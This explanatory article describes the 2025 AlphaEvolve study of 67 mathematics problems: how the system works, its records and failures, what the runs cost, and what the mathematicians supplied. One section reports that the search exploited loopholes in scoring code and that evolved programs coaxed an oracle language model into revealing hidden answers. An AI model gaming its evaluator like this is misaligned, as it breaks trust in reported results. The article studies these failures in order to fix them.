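# AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems: the 2025 study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner

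## What was tested, and how does AlphaEvolve search for mathematical objects?

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites computer programs and a scoring program selects which versions to keep. In 2025, the mathematicians Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some open and some with known answers. Their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), covers every problem, including those they tried only briefly and those where the system did badly. They posted it on 3 November 2025 and revised it twice that December.

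Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner work at Google DeepMind, and Wagner helped to build the system, according to the company's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Javier Gómez-Serrano is a mathematician at Brown University, and Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, is at the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper's online companion, Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes Gómez-Serrano and Tao's role as "supervision, problem selection, review, analysis and commentary". The study was therefore not an outside test. The openness of the results largely makes up for that, since anyone can check a mathematical object once it is public, and the repository holds prompts, scoring code and evolved programs for many of the problems. It does not hold the code that runs AlphaEvolve, so at first outsiders could check the finds but not repeat the search.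 The tool has since become available to outsiders, first through a private preview on Google Cloud, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced in December 2025, and then on general release in July 2026.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) first described the system publicly in May 2025 in *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind white paper that reported results on more than 50 mathematical problems alongside work on data centres and chips. That paper overlaps with the November one. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the four mathematicians began in January 2025, took up a new problem every day or two, and had tried all 67 by late May, with small improvements on 23. The November paper goes through these problems one at a time, including the failures, describes a way of running the system that aims at general formulas, and measures what the runs cost.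 It covers one kind of system in 2025, and AI has since moved well beyond it. By early 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, AI had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little human help.

### Extremal problems and their two bounds

Most of the 67 problems are extremal problems, in which the goal is to find how large or small a quantity can be among all objects that satisfy given conditions. One example is the kissing number, the largest number of unit balls that can touch a central unit ball without overlapping each other. In three dimensions, an arrangement of twelve balls proves that the kissing number is at least twelve, and a computer can check the arrangement by measuring the distances between centres. The arrangement doesn't show whether thirteen would fit, a question Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694. Settling it required a proof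 that covered every possible arrangement, which nobody had until the twentieth century.

An explicit object of this sort is called a construction. It proves a lower bound if the problem asks for a maximum and an upper bound if it asks for a minimum. The opposite bound is a claim about all possible objects, so finding better examples can't prove it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve mostly to find constructions. When the objects were functions, which form an infinite-dimensional space, they first restricted the search to a finite-dimensional family, such as functions that are constant on each of a fixed number of steps.

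### The evolutionary loop

Before AlphaEvolve's search loop begins, the user writes an evaluator, the code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The evaluator is usually short for mathematical problems. If the aim is a large graph with some property, it runs the program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and uses the graph's size as the score. The user also supplies a starting program, which must run but can score poorly; Novikov and colleagues allow even one-line functions that return a constant.

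1. The system draws a parent program from its database, together with some earlier programs that did well, and builds a prompt out of their code, their scores and the user's instructions.
2. A language model replies with edits to the parent, each consisting of a stretch of existing code and the stretch that should replace it. For short programs it can write out the whole thing afresh.
3. The system applies the edits and runs the resulting child program, and the evaluator scores it.
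4. The child goes into the database with its score, where later prompts can draw on it.

AlphaEvolve selects parent programs from a database. Always picking the top scorer would soon fill the population with near copies of one program, so the database also keeps some weaker programs that differ from the leaders, and selection balances high scores against variety. Language models tend to make plausible mistakes, but the design does not need the model to be right very often, because a program made by a bad edit gets a low score and has few descendants.

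To find a graph or a set of points, AlphaEvolve searches among programs that generate such objects. The usual method would be to start with a random graph, add or remove an edge, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat until nothing helps. That is fast, but it tends to get stuck on messy graphs that no single change improves and that are still far from the best. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the advantage of searching among programs with graphs on 50 vertices that contain no triangle and no cycle of length four. Several quite different short programs produce the one with the most edges, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, so the search has many ways to reach it, while most of the messy graphs have no short program. Changing one line of a program can also alter every edge at once in a coordinated way, which single-edge changes cannot do. The bias towards short code therefore favours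 symmetry and pattern, which helps when the best object has a pattern. Novikov and colleagues suspect that a different set-up works better for objects without much symmetry.

The idea of evolving programs with a language model came from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to beat best known results by pairing a language model with a systematic evaluator. The white paper sets the two systems side by side:

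| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | an entire code file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a larger model | no benefit | benefits |

These are the developers' own figures for typical behaviour, not a controlled comparison on the same problems. Still, the longer evaluation time and the smaller number of samples are connected, because when each program can run for a long time, the system can work with far fewer programs from the language model. The mathematicians relied heavily on this.

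### Search mode: an autocorrelation inequality

The first problem the team tried went poorly. They asked AlphaEvolve to propose a mathematical function directly, so each call to the language model produced only one candidate, and the calls were the bottleneck. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator also score thousands of variants of each function, made by simple transformations they had chosen. This restricted the system, and the results were weak (the evaluator also had a loophole). But the team kept the idea of doing more computation per call and developed it into what they call search mode.

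In search mode, the evolving program searches for a construction rather than writing one down directly. It has a fixed time budget, which was 1,000 seconds in one example from Novikov and colleagues, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow, compute-intensive call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates.

Problem 6.2 in the paper shows how this works. It arises in the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. The problem asks for the largest constant $C$ such that every non-negative function $f$ satisfies

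$$\max_{-1/2 \le t \le 1/2} \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx \;\ge\; C\left(\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^2 .$$

The integral on the left is the autoconvolution of $f$, which is calculated by flipping the function, shifting it by $t$, multiplying it by the original and integrating the product. For any $f$ on the interval from $-1/4$ to $1/4$, the ratio of the left side to the squared integral on the right is an upper bound on $C$, so a lower ratio is a better score.

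The constant function $f = 1$ on the interval has integral $1/2$, whose square is $1/4$. Its autoconvolution at $t$ is the length of the overlap between the interval and its shifted copy, $1/2 - |t|$, which peaks at $1/2$ when $t = 0$. The score is therefore $(1/2)/(1/4) = 2$.

The constant function scores poorly because of that peak. The total area under the autoconvolution always equals $(\int f)^2$, and it lies over an interval of length 1, so a perfectly flat autoconvolution would score 1 and anything uneven scores more. A good $f$ therefore spreads the area out. Doubling the height of the left half of the constant function lowers the score to $16/9$, about 1.78. Raising the left end further leads to the formula $f(x) = 1/\sqrt{2x + 1/2}$, which tends to infinity at the left end. Its integral is 1, and its autoconvolution equals $\pi/2$ for all $t$ between $-1/2$ and $0$, then falls.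 The score is therefore $\pi/2$, about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible.

Numerical searches over step functions showed otherwise; ten steps are enough to get below $\pi/2$. If the steps have heights $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the score is

$$\frac{2n \cdot \max_k \sum_{i+j=k} h_i h_j}{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2},$$

since the autoconvolution of a step function is made of straight segments and must peak at one of the joints. The evaluator needs only a few lines of code to compute this, with no approximate integration. With all heights equal to 1 the formula gives 2 again.

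Earlier researchers had lowered the upper bound on $C$ to 1.50992 this way. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053 in the white paper, and then to 1.5032 after the team described a known optimization method in the prompt. Other mathematicians have proved that $C$ is at least 1.28, so the new function narrows a wide gap only slightly. The function is highly irregular, and nobody would have written it down as a formula. Here the preference for simple programs applies to the search method and no longer to the function it finds.

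Each new program in such a run starts from the best construction found so far. If every program began from scratch, it would use most of its 1,000 seconds repeating earlier programs' progress, and the evaluator would reward whatever gets quickly from 2 to about 1.52. Near the record, the remaining gains are tiny, and a method that makes large random changes will almost never find them. Starting from the current best tests whether a program can improve on that particular function. Programs that make big, crude changes tend to win early in the run, while later winners make fine adjustments. Several programs in succession often produce the final function, which none of them could have produced alone, so the last program may explain very little about how the function was found.

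### Generalizer mode: an Olympiad tiling problem

A record for one step function or one grid size gives little information about other sizes. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a single program that takes the problem size $n$ as input and must return a good construction for every $n$. The evaluator runs the program on many sizes, small and large, and averages the scores. The team hoped that brute force would solve the small cases and that the language model, with those solutions in its prompt, would find a pattern that also works for the large ones. They often deliberately limited the prompt to the best solutions for small $n$, and found that programs generalized better when the prompt contained less data.

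The easiest test to follow is Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The goal is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible along the lines of a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple construction leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills each row on either side of it with one strip. This takes $2n - 2$ tiles on an $n$ by $n$ grid, or 4,048 here. The minimum is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$, rounded up. Since 2025 is $45^2$, this is $2025 + 90 - 3 = 2{,}112$.

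On a 4 by 4 grid, the diagonal method takes six tiles, while the best arrangement takes five. It has a 2 by 2 square in the middle and four dominoes around it like a pinwheel. A brute-force search finds this arrangement immediately, but it is hard to see how to extend the pinwheel to a grid with four million squares.

Georgiev and colleagues asked for a function that takes $n$ and returns a tiling. The evaluator counted the tiles and added a penalty for broken rules. Overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite, but a row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares added only the size of the error. A nearly valid tiling therefore scored better than one with large errors, which guided the search toward valid tilings. Between rounds, the language model had access to the earlier programs and their tilings of small grids.

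AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all perfect squares, including the 2,112-tile solution for the Olympiad grid. Some of the programs built the right pattern directly, while others produced a correct tiling without any principle that explained why it worked. The prompt specified a construction valid for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, and the results on other sizes were erratic. This is to be expected, because the optimal pattern for squares differs slightly from the optimal pattern in general, and the scoring did not reward programs for doing well on other sizes. Testing only on squares probably also made the task easier than the one the contestants faced.

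Finding the tiling is the lesser part of the Olympiad problem. A full solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer than 2,112 tiles, which AlphaEvolve had no way to do. Still, Deep Think, Google's reasoning model, had failed to find even the tiling. The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaEvolve could try one program after another and get an exact score each time, though that kind of trial and error is what helps in finding a tiling.

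### What the runs cost

The team also used Problem 6.2 to measure costs, because its evaluator is fast. In the first experiment they varied the number of parallel threads, each of which makes its own calls to the language model and shares its best constructions with the others. They averaged 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20, for a total of 200 threads per setting. More threads reached good constructions sooner but used more calls in total, so running fewer threads saves money if there is time to wait. The team calls these results noisy, and the average for 20 threads comes from only ten runs.

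The second experiment compared language models, with 50 runs on a cheap model and 20 on an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to do equally well, but its price per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) was roughly 15 times lower for input and 30 times lower for output. If the calls were of similar length, it therefore cost much less to get the same result. The cheapest way to beat the earlier record on Problem 6.2 was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few US dollars in language-model calls. That figure excludes the computing time of the searches themselves and the time of the people who set them up.

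The result for Problem 6.2 doesn't show what discoveries cost in general, because that problem is easy to score and repeated attempts work well on it. The gap in calls between the models tended to widen on harder problems. For Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. For every point in a finite geometry, a Nikodym set contains almost all of some line through that point. Novikov and colleagues had also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with a stronger underlying model.

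Even so, some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. The white paper had already described a mix of two models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash supplying ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro supplying occasional better ones. The November paper suggests that variety is another reason to mix models: a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but different, and a search that can discard failures with little computation can benefit from them.

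## On which problems did it beat, match or miss the best known results?

AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to the tally Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026. It fell short on the other eight.

Mathematicians had solved some of the 67 problems long ago, so AlphaEvolve's overall record is not a success rate on open problems. One example is the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform. A bell curve is known to be the best function for this inequality. AlphaEvolve proposed it within one or two rounds, and Georgiev and colleagues think the language model simply recognized the inequality. The list ends with the Olympiad tiling problem, a game of guessing functions and some logic puzzles, none of which are research problems.

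The improvements in the tally also vary widely in size. One new record changes the sixth decimal place, while another closes almost two thirds of the gap to the theoretical limit. And many problems have several cases. For example, the paper gives kissing numbers for dimensions 1 to 11, but AlphaEvolve improved only the one for dimension 11.

### The improvements

The table gives some of the clearer gains, as they stood in the 2025 paper.

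| Problem | What the number measures | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | balls touching a central ball (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Difference bases | marks squared, divided by length measured (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Sums and differences (Problem 6.44) | an exponent (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 |
| Flat autoconvolutions (Problem 6.3) | flatness, at most 1 (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
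| No isosceles triangles | points on a 64 by 64 grid (higher is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Ring loading | worst extra load on a ring network when no demand may be split (higher is better) | 1.1 | 1.119 |
| Moving sofa in three dimensions | volume of the object (higher is better) | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Packing 11 unit cubes | side of the cube that holds them (lower is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |

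For the kissing number in dimension 11, the evaluator placed 593 unit balls against the central one and added up their overlaps. AlphaEvolve brought the total below about $10^{-20}$, small enough for a simple argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The best upper bound is 868, so the kissing number could still be far higher than 593.

A difference basis is like a ruler with few marks. With marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6, every whole length from 1 to 6 is the distance between two marks. Squaring the number of marks and dividing by the longest length gives $4^2/6$, or about 2.667. The goal is to make this ratio as low as possible, and it can't go below 2.434. The earlier record was a ruler with 128 marks that measures every length up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve beat this record only after the team supplied code for a classical family of difference bases.

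Problem 6.44 compares the sums and differences of whole numbers. A set usually has more differences than sums, since $a+b$ and $b+a$ are the same number but $a-b$ and $b-a$ are not. The set $\{0, 1, 3\}$ has six different sums and seven different differences. An inequality from the earlier literature turns any suitable finite set $U$ that contains 0 and no negative numbers into a lower bound on the exponent:

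$$1 + \frac{\log\left(|U-U|/|U+U|\right)}{\log(2\max U + 1)}.$$

Here $|U-U|$ and $|U+U|$ are the numbers of distinct differences and sums. For $\{0, 1, 3\}$ the bound is about 1.079. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 integers that gives 1.1479 and, in a longer run, a set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584. This inequality cannot give a bound above 1.25 for any set.

Problem 6.3 scores the autoconvolution from Problem 6.2 directly on how flat it is. A perfectly flat autoconvolution that drops straight to zero at both ends would score 1. A constant function scores 2/3 because its autoconvolution is triangular. AlphaEvolve's best function has 50,000 steps, and the team expects more steps to raise the score further.

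Some of the improvements have not yet been proved. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found several designs with fewer points than any in the literature, but only as numerical solutions with an error below $10^{-8}$. Georgiev and colleagues did not prove that exact solutions lie nearby and left this to future work.

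The team also rejected one apparent improvement. The goal in the sum-product problem is to find a set of $N$ numbers with few different sums and few different products. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, with $N$ close to $\sqrt{p}$, the larger of these two counts is about $N^{3/2}$ in the best known constructions. AlphaEvolve got slightly below that for primes around a billion. After analysing the program it produced, the team concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear as $p$ grew.

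### The Erdős problems

Several of the 67 are questions of Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. AlphaEvolve's results on these were modest.

In the minimum overlap problem, one splits the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of $n$ and counts how often each difference occurs between a member of one set and a member of the other. The aim is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. For large $n$, this minimum count is roughly a fixed fraction of $n$, which earlier work had placed between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924.

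Another problem is to find the largest set of numbers up to $N$ such that $ab+1$ is divisible by a square larger than 1 for any $a$ and $b$ in the set (including $a = b$). The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 have this property, since $7 \times 7 + 1 = 50$ is divisible by 25. AlphaEvolve easily found this set, matching the best known result, but found no larger one. Shortly before the team finished the paper, a new proof showed that no larger set exists once $N$ is large enough.

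Erdős also asked how large the total side length of squares packed into a unit square can be. With $k^2$ equal squares the total is $k$, and the question is whether adding one more square can ever raise it. AlphaEvolve matched the best known packings for 10, 12, 14, 17, 26, 37 and 50 squares but not for some larger numbers. The team thought a better packing unlikely and turned to other problems. The question has since been settled. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a collection of open and recently solved problems, dates the solution to July 2026 and credits an AI system with the key mathematics.

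The factorial problem is to write $N!$ as a product of $N$ factors and make the smallest factor as large as possible. For example, $6! = 720 = 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5$, and the smallest factor can't be larger than 2 because six factors of at least 3 would multiply to at least $3^6 = 729$. The team used code by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as the benchmark and let AlphaEvolve start from its output. For $N$ between 80 and 600, they list 20 values where AlphaEvolve did better. For $N = 200$, for instance, its smallest factor was 59, compared with 56 for the benchmark. Later versions of the paper behind the benchmark introduced an integer programming method that computes the exact answer for every $N$ in the range. AlphaEvolve's answers matched the exact ones in ten of the 20 cases and were too low by one to three in the others.

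AI did much better on Erdős's questions in 2026. The best-known case is the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine covered in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, but that conjecture was not among the study's 67 problems.

### When a better object was already known

AlphaEvolve's weaknesses are clearest on problems where a better construction existed and the search didn't find it. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the aim is a long sequence of plus and minus ones in which, for every $d$, the running total of terms $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on stays within the range −2 to 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without help and 380 with a hint. The team suggests that another hint, to use a SAT solver (software for large systems of yes-or-no constraints), might have helped, but they ran out of time to try it.

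The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is a harder test than Hausdorff–Young, because the best constant is known, at about 1.5675, but the natural candidate functions don't reach it. The language models also showed no sign of recognizing the problem in the form the team gave them. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 in search mode and, after hints based on a published construction, about 1.533 in generalizer mode. Both results exceed 1.5, which mathematicians had for a while believed was the answer, but fall short of the true value.

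AlphaEvolve also fell short on a relative of Problem 6.44, which asks how many differences a set can have for a given number of sums. The best known construction, a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) of integer points in a very high-dimensional space, gives an exponent of 1.2715. AlphaEvolve reached about 1.21 in a few hours without hints. This suggests that it has trouble when a good answer requires a change of viewpoint, although a few hours is not a long trial.

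AlphaEvolve also fell short of the best known result in a test on the prime number theorem, which the team made hard on purpose. The theorem is that the number of primes up to $x$, divided by $x/\log x$, tends to 1 as $x$ grows. Elementary methods use a well-chosen list of weights to prove weaker lower bounds on this ratio, and the best such bound the paper cites is about 0.9926. The team told AlphaEvolve only that the hidden score was related to number theory. It still found the Möbius function, which is the right ingredient, and reached 0.938. The people who set the earlier record knew what problem they were solving, so the gap between the two figures is not a fair measure of AlphaEvolve's search.

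In the Tammes problem, where the goal is to spread points over a sphere so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible, AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for small numbers of points. It fell slightly behind at 50 points and further behind at 200.

### When the known value may be the best possible

Turán's problem for the tetrahedron, which is about 80 years old, is to find the largest share of all the triples of $n$ points that one can select without selecting all four triples of any four points. Several constructions achieve a share of 5/9, or about 0.5556, for large $n$. The best proved upper bound is 0.561666, and the conjecture is that 5/9 is the true answer. If so, no search could beat it. In runs with patterns of 10 to 30 vertices, AlphaEvolve usually found a 5/9 construction in a single step but never improved on it. The team had called the attempt a long shot.

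The search reached the record of 5/9 immediately but did not beat it, so this failure differs from stopping at 380 when 1,160 is possible. The result gives some reason to think that no small pattern beats 5/9, but it can't rule out a large or irregular one.

Earlier work had shown that seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, and AlphaEvolve found such an arrangement with an error of about $10^{-23}$. For eight cylinders it could not get the error below 0.003. Counting the constraints also suggests that eight is unlikely to work, because 28 pairs must touch and only 26 numbers can be adjusted, so a solution would need a coincidence.

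### Searches for counterexamples

For some conjectures, AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample and found none. When the team wrote the paper, nobody could tell whether the search was too weak or the conjectures were true, but much of the answer became known in 2026.

| Conjecture | What it claims | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sendov | if all zeros of a polynomial lie in the unit disk, each has a critical point within distance 1 | proved |
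| Crouzeix | applying a polynomial to a matrix gives a result at most twice as large as the polynomial gets on a certain region of the plane | proved |
| Sidorenko | for a given density of edges, random-like graphs contain the fewest copies of any bipartite graph | counterexample released |
| Erdős–Gyárfás | a graph in which every vertex has at least three neighbours contains a cycle of length 4, 8, 16 or another power of 2 | open |

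For Sendov's conjecture, AlphaEvolve found only the expected extreme cases, such as $z^n - 1$, whose zeros all lie at distance 1 from its only critical point. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for degrees up to eight and for all sufficiently high degrees. L. Mazur gave a computer-assisted proof in August 2026, and Tao then published an account of it and a Lean formalization. *Geometry-Guided Proof Distillation for Sendov's Conjecture* (2026) cites both of Tao's publications.

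The team also tried stronger versions of Sendov's conjecture, which should be easier to disprove if they are false. These include a family of conjectures by Julius Borcea that require the zeros to be close to the centre only on average. AlphaEvolve concentrated on the strongest of these and found no counterexample, even when the team penalized it for returning to familiar polynomials. *A proof of Borcea's quadratic variance conjecture* (2026) now appears to prove a slightly weaker conjecture in the family too.

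On Crouzeix's conjecture, AlphaEvolve tried matrices of various sizes and never found a ratio above 2. The best proved upper bound at the time was $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.414, which did not rule out a larger ratio. Lorist and Schwenninger (2026) ruled it out in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* by proving that the constant is 2. *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* (2026) lists two further proofs, by Jin and by Luo.

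In a preprint dated 23 September 2026, "A counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture", OpenAI reported that the conjecture is false. *Goodman-type lower bounds for odd cycles I* (2026) cites the preprint. Yao and colleagues still listed the conjecture as open in October, probably because they had missed the preprint. AlphaEvolve had tried only one bipartite graph, the smallest for which the conjecture was unsettled, so its failure to find a counterexample there was not evidence about other graphs.

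The Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture doesn't suit AlphaEvolve well, since a graph either is a counterexample or isn't. The team devised a score that counted the forbidden cycles and tried to reduce it to zero on graphs with up to 40 vertices. *Small graphs without power-of-two cycles* (2026) has since raised the lower bound on the size of a counterexample to 24 vertices, so more than half of the sizes in that range were too small for one.

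AlphaEvolve thus found no counterexample to two true conjectures and one false one. A failed search is weak evidence that a conjecture holds, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the space the search covered.

Yao and colleagues have turned recently solved problems into a benchmark for AI agents. They list the AlphaEvolve repository among existing collections of open problems, and their main test of 40 solved problems includes both Crouzeix's conjecture and the squares in a square. Each agent had one attempt per problem and three hours to write a proof in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. Without internet access, the best of seven agents solved seven of the 40. With access, the best solved 27, but nearly always after downloading the published solution. The agents included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, which are not their makers' strongest models.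 An AI system had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark, so low scores don't show that AI can't settle such questions.

### Could experts or ordinary optimization have done as well?

Georgiev and colleagues largely accept that a specialist or a standard optimization program could have found each of the 23 improvements. They see the advantage as speed and breadth, since setting up a problem usually took them at most a few hours and they weren't experts in many of the fields. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the results, while the team got comparable ones in a day or two.

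The evidence from later work on the same problems is mixed. On Problem 6.2, the mathematician Damek Davis tried a range of optimization methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result. This supports the team, but it shows only that ordinary methods don't easily beat AlphaEvolve's record. They might still have beaten the older one.

On Problem 6.3, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li, working independently, then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based optimization, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts all the steps of the function in the direction that raises the score fastest. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for longer. Within a few hours it also found gradient methods, then added other tricks and reached 0.961. It is hard to say how much of the final gain came from those tricks and how much from using a function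 with 50,000 steps.

People have since improved on AlphaEvolve's result for Problem 6.44. After the white paper announced a bound of 1.1584, two further papers raised it to 1.173050 and then 1.173077, using methods closer to the original human construction. Their combined improvement was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous record. Without the announcement, nobody might have returned to the problem so soon.

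On a smaller scale, others also improved some of AlphaEvolve's packings. Its packing of 12 hexagons inside a larger one was not fully symmetric, and Johann Schellhorn refined both this packing and the one for 11. For packing circles in a square, others improved AlphaEvolve's record in the later decimal places, and a short new AlphaEvolve run then beat their result. The team says further gains on that problem mostly depend on how much computing one is willing to pay for.

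A probability puzzle best supports the claim about speed. Four numbers come independently from the same distribution, and the goal is to choose the distribution so that the first three add up to less than twice the fourth as often as possible. For about six months the best known probability was 0.367. AlphaEvolve reached 0.389 within a few hours with no expert hints. Two specialists, Bellec and Fritz, got further, to 0.400695, and proved an upper limit of 0.417. AlphaEvolve's improvement on 0.367 was about two thirds as large as theirs.

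The comparison is less reliable for the touching cylinders. AlphaEvolve took two hours for seven cylinders, while the earlier computation took about four months of processor time for one solution and a month for another. But the earlier researchers proved that exact solutions exist, and AlphaEvolve produced only a very accurate approximation.

AlphaEvolve's breadth is harder to test, because each of these rivals worked on a single problem. A fair comparison would give a similar team all 67 problems, with standard optimization software and a day or two for each. Georgiev and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

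## What did the mathematicians have to supply?

For every run, a person first chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. Some of the 67 problems came from colleagues. Goran Žužić, for example, suggested the ring loading problem and provided the scoring code. The problem of difference bases came from a literature search using Google's Gemini 2.5. Georgiev and colleagues often added hints to the prompt. After a run, they still had to work out what the program had produced, whether it was new and how to prove anything about it.

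### Evaluators without loopholes

AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score best, so the search tends to find any mistakes in the evaluator. The team calls this the "cheating phenomenon". They could follow it most closely on a problem with a known answer.

The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large graph can have when a given share of its pairs of vertices are joined by an edge. At a share of 1/2, the graph can have no triangles, because its vertices can be split into two equal groups with edges only between the groups. With three equal groups, the share rises to 2/3, and 2/9 of all triples of vertices form triangles. Razborov proved the exact minimum for every share. From 1/2 onwards, the curve of this minimum is a chain of arcs that bulge upwards.

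The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 lists of numbers without saying what they were for. The evaluator turned each list into a graph and plotted its share of edges and its share of triangles as a point. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to make this area as small as possible. It soon got an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, although no collection of graphs can achieve this.

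The straight lines caused the error. At a share of 7/12, halfway between the two examples above, the line joining them has height 0.111, but no large graph gets below about 0.119. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible.

The team repaired the evaluator using two facts about the true minimum. It never falls as the share of edges grows, and it rises at most three times as fast as that share. They drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then scored the area below all of these lines. This score cannot drop below the true area. At 7/12, the two example graphs now give an upper bound of 0.222, which is valid but far too high. The gaps are much smaller with 100 points. AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve when it used the new score.

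Razborov's theorem made this mistake easy to spot. On an open problem, a score that is slightly too good could pass for a record.

The first problem the team tried, Problem 6.6, is to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. AlphaEvolve's scores were too high to be right, since earlier work had proved that the score cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically from a limited number of points. A sufficiently irregular function can look much better than it is under such estimates, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing one. The team would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, as in Problem 6.2.

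Other evaluators needed similar precautions. Nearly parallel cylinders can seem to touch because of rounding errors, so the evaluator for touching cylinders accepted only contacts inside a cube of side 100. For a question about distances between a polygon's corners, the team divided the score by the square of the shortest side, which removed the reward for placing two corners very close together.

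A language model inside the evaluator is another weak point. In the function-guessing game near the end of the paper, a program earned 1,000 units for each hidden function it identified. It could pay 1 unit for the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle" that knew the function. The oracle was a cheap language model, and some of the evolved programs got it to reveal the function.

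Even a correct evaluator can be a poor guide. For the cylinders, the obvious score is the number of pairs that touch, but most small movements leave that number unchanged, so the search can't tell whether it is getting closer. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart. The team therefore minimized

$$\sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the axes of cylinders $i$ and $j$. Moving a pair from distance 2.5 to 2.1 lowers its penalty from 0.25 to 0.01, although the pair still doesn't touch. This score made the search faster and more successful. For the Erdős discrepancy problem, where the natural score is the length of a sequence, the team added a fraction that depended on how badly the next term broke the rule.

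### Hints

An experiment with Nikodym sets best shows how much a hint can matter. A finite field is a number system with only $q$ elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and the plane over it has $q^2$ points. A set of points in this plane is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on some line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to find a Nikodym set that leaves out as many points as possible. When $q$ is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$.

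Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about $q \log q$ points of the plane. The team repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and later several that left out the full amount. For $q = 10{,}201$, where the plane has 104 million points, the number left out rises from roughly 94,000 to 1.03 million, ignoring constants.

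The hint contained no method, and the team seems to have been surprised by its effect. Perhaps a distant target makes the language model abandon an approach that it would otherwise keep refining. But someone has to know the target, and on an open problem they can only guess it.

For difference bases, the team had to supply much more, namely working code for Singer difference sets. A small example is the set $\{0, 1, 3\}$ modulo 7, where each remainder from 1 to 6 is the difference of exactly one ordered pair. AlphaEvolve then turned such sets into a better difference basis.

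Hints can also hold the search back. In the discrepancy problem, the team suggested sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so, meaning that the sign at position $mn$ is the product of the signs at $m$ and $n$ whenever $m$ and $n$ have no common factor. This hint took AlphaEvolve from 200 terms to 380 in the same amount of time. But the longest exactly multiplicative sequence that obeys the rule has only 344 terms, less than a third of the longest possible length, so the hint led to a family of good sequences that does not contain the best ones. Georgiev and colleagues noticed that AlphaEvolve generally gets as much as it can out of a piece of advice but keeps to its main idea.

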